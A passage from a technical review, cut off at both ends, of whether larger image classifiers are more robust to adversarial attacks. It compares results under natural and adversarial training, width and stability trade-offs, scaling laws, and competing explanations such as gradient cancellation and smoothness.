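These results prove that the earlier attacks understated how far some reconstructions can change, but they are less conclusive about why. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues show that the old attacks' gradients cluster near zero and that GRILL's are more spread out. However, multiplying two distortions changes the scale of the loss, and that alone can make gradients larger.

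They also compared GRILL with a simpler attack that maximises only $\sum_k \delta_k$. If $\nabla\delta^*$ had vanished completely, GRILL's gradient would be the simpler attack's gradient multiplied by $\delta^*$. The direction would be the same, and the optimiser they used, Adam, largely compensates for differences in scale, so the two attacks should have performed similarly. But GRILL did clearly better on both NVAE and DiffAE, so the gradient of the reconstruction had probably weakened but still carried some useful information.

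## Whether larger networks are robust under reliable attacks

An ordinary network has one loss gradient for each image, so an evaluator can't average the wrong gradients, but rounding and poor attack settings can still make the results misleading. Larger networks usually do better than smaller ones in tests with strong attacks. The size of the advantage depends on whether the networks had natural training, which uses only unaltered images, or adversarial training. With natural training, even over-parameterised networks misclassify almost every image when attacked within the usual perturbation limits.

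### Early results for natural training

Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network for MNIST that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with one ten times as wide. After natural training, the larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, especially when the perturbations were small. Later papers credit them with a broader claim than this. Their findings about capacity and PGD concern adversarial training.

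The gain was also too small to make larger networks robust. A larger MNIST network, with 32 and 64 filters, classified 99.2% of clean images correctly after natural training but only 6.4% of images perturbed by FGSM at a budget of 0.3.

Ali Borji looked for the same trend in 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to a million parameters, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* reports that performance under FGSM and 20-step PGD rose with size and then levelled off, though some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. But the main plots average clean and robust accuracy. If clean accuracy rises with size from 60% to 80% while robust accuracy stays at 10%, the average rises from 35% to 45% even though the larger network resists no more attacks. When Borji divided by clean accuracy to correct for this, the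 trend was weaker but still there.

Neither study checked whether the attack worked equally well at every network size. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD seriously, with 100,000 restarts, but on only a handful of images. Borji's PGD took steps of 2/255, so 20 steps could change a pixel by at most 0.16, about half the usual MNIST budget.

### Stronger attacks on naturally trained networks

Gupta and colleagues tested whether failed attacks explained the conflicting results on network size. They used fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, and ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each design they trained ten networks of increasing width. The narrowest was too small to fit the training data perfectly, and the widest was over-parameterised. They attacked every network with PGD over a range of budgets, plotted the error rate against the budget, and compared the areas under the curves.

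The over-parameterised networks had clearly lower error rates in all three designs. Their robustness kept improving at sizes where extra parameters no longer helped on clean images, so higher clean accuracy can't fully explain the improvement.

AutoAttack gave the same ranking, and none of the six indicators of attack failure was triggered. Gupta and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a loss based on the logits instead of cross-entropy, so a saturated softmax could not have masked the gradient. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

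These checks matter because the PGD settings look weak. The attack took 100 steps of size 0.001. If that is the $\ell_2$ length of a step, the attack could move an image by at most 0.1, but the largest budget for the convolutional networks was 3.0. If each step changed every pixel by 0.001, it could move a 784-pixel image by at most 2.8. AutoAttack chooses its own step sizes, so its agreement with PGD is better evidence than the PGD curves alone.

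This makes it unlikely that the whole trend is an illusion. A hidden attack failure would have to grow with width, persist when the loss changes, and also affect a random search. Such a failure is still possible, because none of the indicators measures cancellation directly. The study compares over-parameterised networks with ones too small to fit their data, so a gain between those two groups doesn't imply that a network already large enough to fit its data becomes more robust with each further doubling.

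### The budgets are small

The $\ell_2$ budgets in this study are small by the usual standards. To compare them with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, suppose the attacker spreads the largest allowed change evenly over the image.

| Networks | Largest $\ell_2$ budget | Change per input number if spread evenly | Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 3.0 | 0.107 | 0.3 |
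| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.4/255 | 8/255 |

The conversion is rough because an $\ell_2$ attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Still, a limit of 8/255 allows a change with nearly six times the $\ell_2$ norm of the largest one in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

Naturally trained networks have almost no accuracy at the usual attack budgets, so it is hard to compare networks of different sizes there. The naturally trained ResNet-18 in Gomes's tests had 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and the one trained by Feng and colleagues had 4.7%. Both networks were heavily over-parameterised, since ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Extra size therefore seems to increase the distance an attacker must move an image, but not by enough to protect it at 8/255.

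### Large pretrained models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained with supervised, self-supervised or contrastive methods. They altered pictures with random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. None of these attacks used gradients. For each type of change, they measured the share of correctly classified pictures that a model misclassified after the change.

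That share fell by about 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, or about 4 points per doubling, but by only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59), and the models differed in design, so size alone does not account for the 13.4-point fall. DINOv2-G, a large self-supervised model, had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%, although some of the other models were trained on about 155 times as much data.

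Gradient cancellation can't produce this trend, because nobody computed a gradient. But these changes aren't chosen to exploit each model's weakest point, so a model may be robust to masks and blur and still fail under PGD. The results support a general benefit of size but don't show that it extends to worst-case attacks.

The evidence on language models is less favourable. In the research that Zimmerli and colleagues review, larger language models are not consistently more robust, even though their ordinary performance improves with size. For a model of fixed size, extra computing power has so far helped attackers more than defenders. Larger models do gain more from defensive training, which could eventually give defenders the advantage.

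### Width and stability in adversarial training

Adversarial training gives a network a harder task, because it must correctly classify the region around each image as well as the image itself. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD examples could end up assigning every image the same class, although networks of the same design classified accurately when trained on unmodified images. The loss on adversarial examples fell as network capacity increased.

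Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that this benefit has a cost. They write the training objective for each image as

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause. TRADES, a widely used variant, replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities.

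An image counts as robust only if the network's prediction is both correct and stable. Wu and colleagues separately measure perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every change within the budget, whether or not it is correct. They trained WideResNets, in which a single factor sets the width, on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. All values are percentages except $\lambda$ and the width factor.

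| Training | $\lambda$ | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Wrong but stable | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 21.5 | 62.7 |
| TRADES | 6 | 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 13.1 | 63.8 |
| TRADES | 18 | 1 | 70.13 | 74.63 | 47.02 | 27.6 | 67.0 |
| TRADES | 18 | 10 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 | 15.6 | 68.6 |
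| Standard | 1 | 1 | 77.30 | 66.48 | 47.99 | 18.5 | 62.1 |
| Standard | 1 | 10 | 85.62 | 61.62 | 50.12 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 69.67 | 72.73 | 47.44 | 25.3 | 68.1 |
| Standard | 2 | 10 | 85.41 | 65.71 | 55.78 | 9.9 | 65.3 |

At a fixed $\lambda$, the wider network is always more accurate and less stable. Its robust accuracy is still higher in every pair. But most of that gain comes from the first widening, and increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy at the smaller values of $\lambda$. Under TRADES with $\lambda = 6$, it fell from 54.45% to 54.18%, a smaller drop than the spread between repeated runs. Under standard adversarial training, it fell at every $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.75, and the drop at 1.25, from 53.10% to 51.97%, was larger than the spread. At $\lambda = 2$, the widest network again had the highest robust accuracy.

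Wu and colleagues conclude from the lower stability that wider networks are more vulnerable. For TRADES, the last two columns suggest a milder conclusion. The narrow network misclassifies many images so firmly that the attack doesn't change its answer, and these count as stable. The wider network classifies more of these images correctly. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, a slightly larger share stays correct under attack in the wider one. With standard adversarial training, that share is smaller in the wider network, so it is less robust.

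The choice of measure matters in theory too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares three kinds of error in adversarially trained linear classifiers. As over-parameterisation grows, two stay roughly constant or rise slightly, while the third falls.

### Steeper gradients and a stronger penalty

Wu and colleagues explain the decline in stability using the local Lipschitz constant. This is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere within the budget, and it limits how far an attacker can raise the loss. They prove that the gradient's length is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$ for fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, where $m$ is the width and $H$ is the number of layers.

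This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the slope grows with width. In the random networks discussed earlier, the typical gradient had the same length at every width. Their measurements are better evidence. During adversarial training, they recorded the largest gradient found in ten attack steps, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Wider networks generally had larger gradients throughout training, whereas gradient cancellation predicts smaller ones.

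The remedy is to increase $\lambda$ along with the width. Under TRADES, the best values of $\lambda$ were 9, 12 and 18 for width factors of 1, 5 and 10, which gave robust accuracies of 48.01%, 55.61% and 56.43%. Researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which put the large one at a disadvantage.

Tuning a wide network directly takes a lot of GPU time, so Wu and colleagues developed Width Adjusted Regularization. They tune $\lambda$ on a narrow network and record the final ratio of its clean loss to its robustness term. While training the wide network, the program raises $\lambda$ when this ratio is below the recorded value and lowers it when the ratio is above. For the widest network, $\lambda$ settled at 16.4 and robust accuracy reached 56.46%. This took 50 hours of GPU time instead of 192.

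The gain from width also holds under different attacks. Between the narrow network with $\lambda = 6$ and the widest with $\lambda = 18$, robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points under PGD, 9.8 under FAB and 8.8 under Square Attack. Square Attack does not use gradients, so the wide network's advantage should have shrunk under it if useless gradients had been protecting the network.

### Where extra width helps

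*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separately varied the width of each of a WideResNet's three stages, which are groups of layers. All the networks were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the search over widths used 20-step PGD at 8/255.

The standard network has a width factor of 10 in every stage, 46 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 52.04%. Narrowing the last stage to a factor of 4 removed 63% of the parameters and raised robust accuracy to 54.28%, while narrowing either of the first two stages to 4 lowered robust accuracy. Depth followed the same pattern, with the five most robust of 125 depth combinations all having a shallow last stage.

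Huang and colleagues suggest that the early stages need capacity to learn from the attacked images, while the last stage has the most direct effect on how steeply the output changes. Narrowing the last stage did reduce the measured steepness, but removing it lowered performance by about two points, so the network still needs some capacity there.

They also prove that the expected Lipschitz constant of a random network is at most the product, over its layers, of $(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j})\,\sigma_j$, where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the typical size of its weights. The bound grows with width if the weights stay the same size. But weights are commonly given size $1/\sqrt{h}$, and then a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs contributes a factor of 2 at any width, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why a wide last stage harms robustness.

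Scaling up the improved design brought quickly diminishing returns:

| Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

The 17-million-parameter design scores 54.99% here but 54.28% in the search over widths. This difference of about 0.7 points is larger than the 0.36-point gain from quadrupling the design's size, so the gain may be noise.

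Part of the benefit of the new design also disappeared under AutoAttack. For two networks with about 67 million parameters each, moving width out of the last stage added 2.3 points under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the gain was 1.6 points under both attacks.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Size also interacts with the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gave adversarial training to WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For data of a given quality, they fitted the loss with

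$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term, so a large network with too little data gains little.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about one percentage point above the record. Their best network, which used more computation and 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

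They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 AI chips of the time. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

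The ceiling may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The team combined their answers with GPT-4's and judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed something else. Leaving those images out raises the network's score to 79.49%. An attack on a robust network can therefore sometimes change an image's true label, even at 8/255.

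### Rival explanations of the gain

If higher clean accuracy explains the advantage of larger networks, the advantage should disappear among images that both the larger and the smaller network classify correctly, whereas cancellation predicts that it should remain. In adversarial training, clean accuracy accounts for most of the gain in at least one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons. Under TRADES with $\lambda = 6$, robust accuracy rose by 6.4 points from the narrowest network to the widest. It would still have risen by 5.4 points if both networks had kept the same share of their correctly classified images correct under attack. The explanation is weaker for natural training, because the networks of Gupta and colleagues kept gaining robustness after their clean accuracy had levelled off.

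A different possibility is that larger networks fit their training data more smoothly. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under broad conditions, a smooth fit requires many parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples, each made of $d$ numbers, more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

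For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072. Without constants, the formula gives a minimum slope of 12 for a model with a million parameters and 1.2 for one with a hundred million. Borji presents *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* as support for this law and reports the law's prediction that a robust model for ImageNet needs on the order of ten billion parameters.

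The law sets a minimum size for a model to fit such data smoothly, but it doesn't show that training will make large models smooth. It also concerns the model's steepest slope over all inputs, which may occur far from any real image. Borji adds that the law uses the $\ell_2$ norm, while the attacks in the replication used $\ell_\infty$.

Smoothness and cancellation make different predictions about data and direction. Under the law, more training examples require more parameters, which can come from extra depth or extra width. The cancellation argument depends on width, and more data should help cancellation by bringing the network closer to a perfect fit. A generally smoother network should also have smaller slopes in every direction, including along the data manifold, whereas cancellation reduces only the gradient orthogonal to the manifold. When Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks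 on a regression task with data on a line, the slope across the line fell with width while the slope along it hardly changed. This result fits cancellation better, but the experiment had only two input dimensions.

A third possible explanation is that large networks are better at learning from adversarial training. If so, the benefit of size should depend on the strength of the penalty and the amount of training data. Both predictions hold in the experiments of Wu and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues. Gradient cancellation predicts neither, and it can't easily explain why wide networks withstand more attacks despite having larger gradients.

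This explanation doesn't cover natural training, where the cause is still unresolved. Gupta and colleagues used gradients to estimate how steep their networks were, and the estimate tracked robustness for the fully connected networks and ResNets. Either smoother fitting or cancellation could produce that result. Telling them apart would require measuring the slopes along and across the data manifold at each width, at the original images and throughout the perturbation budget.
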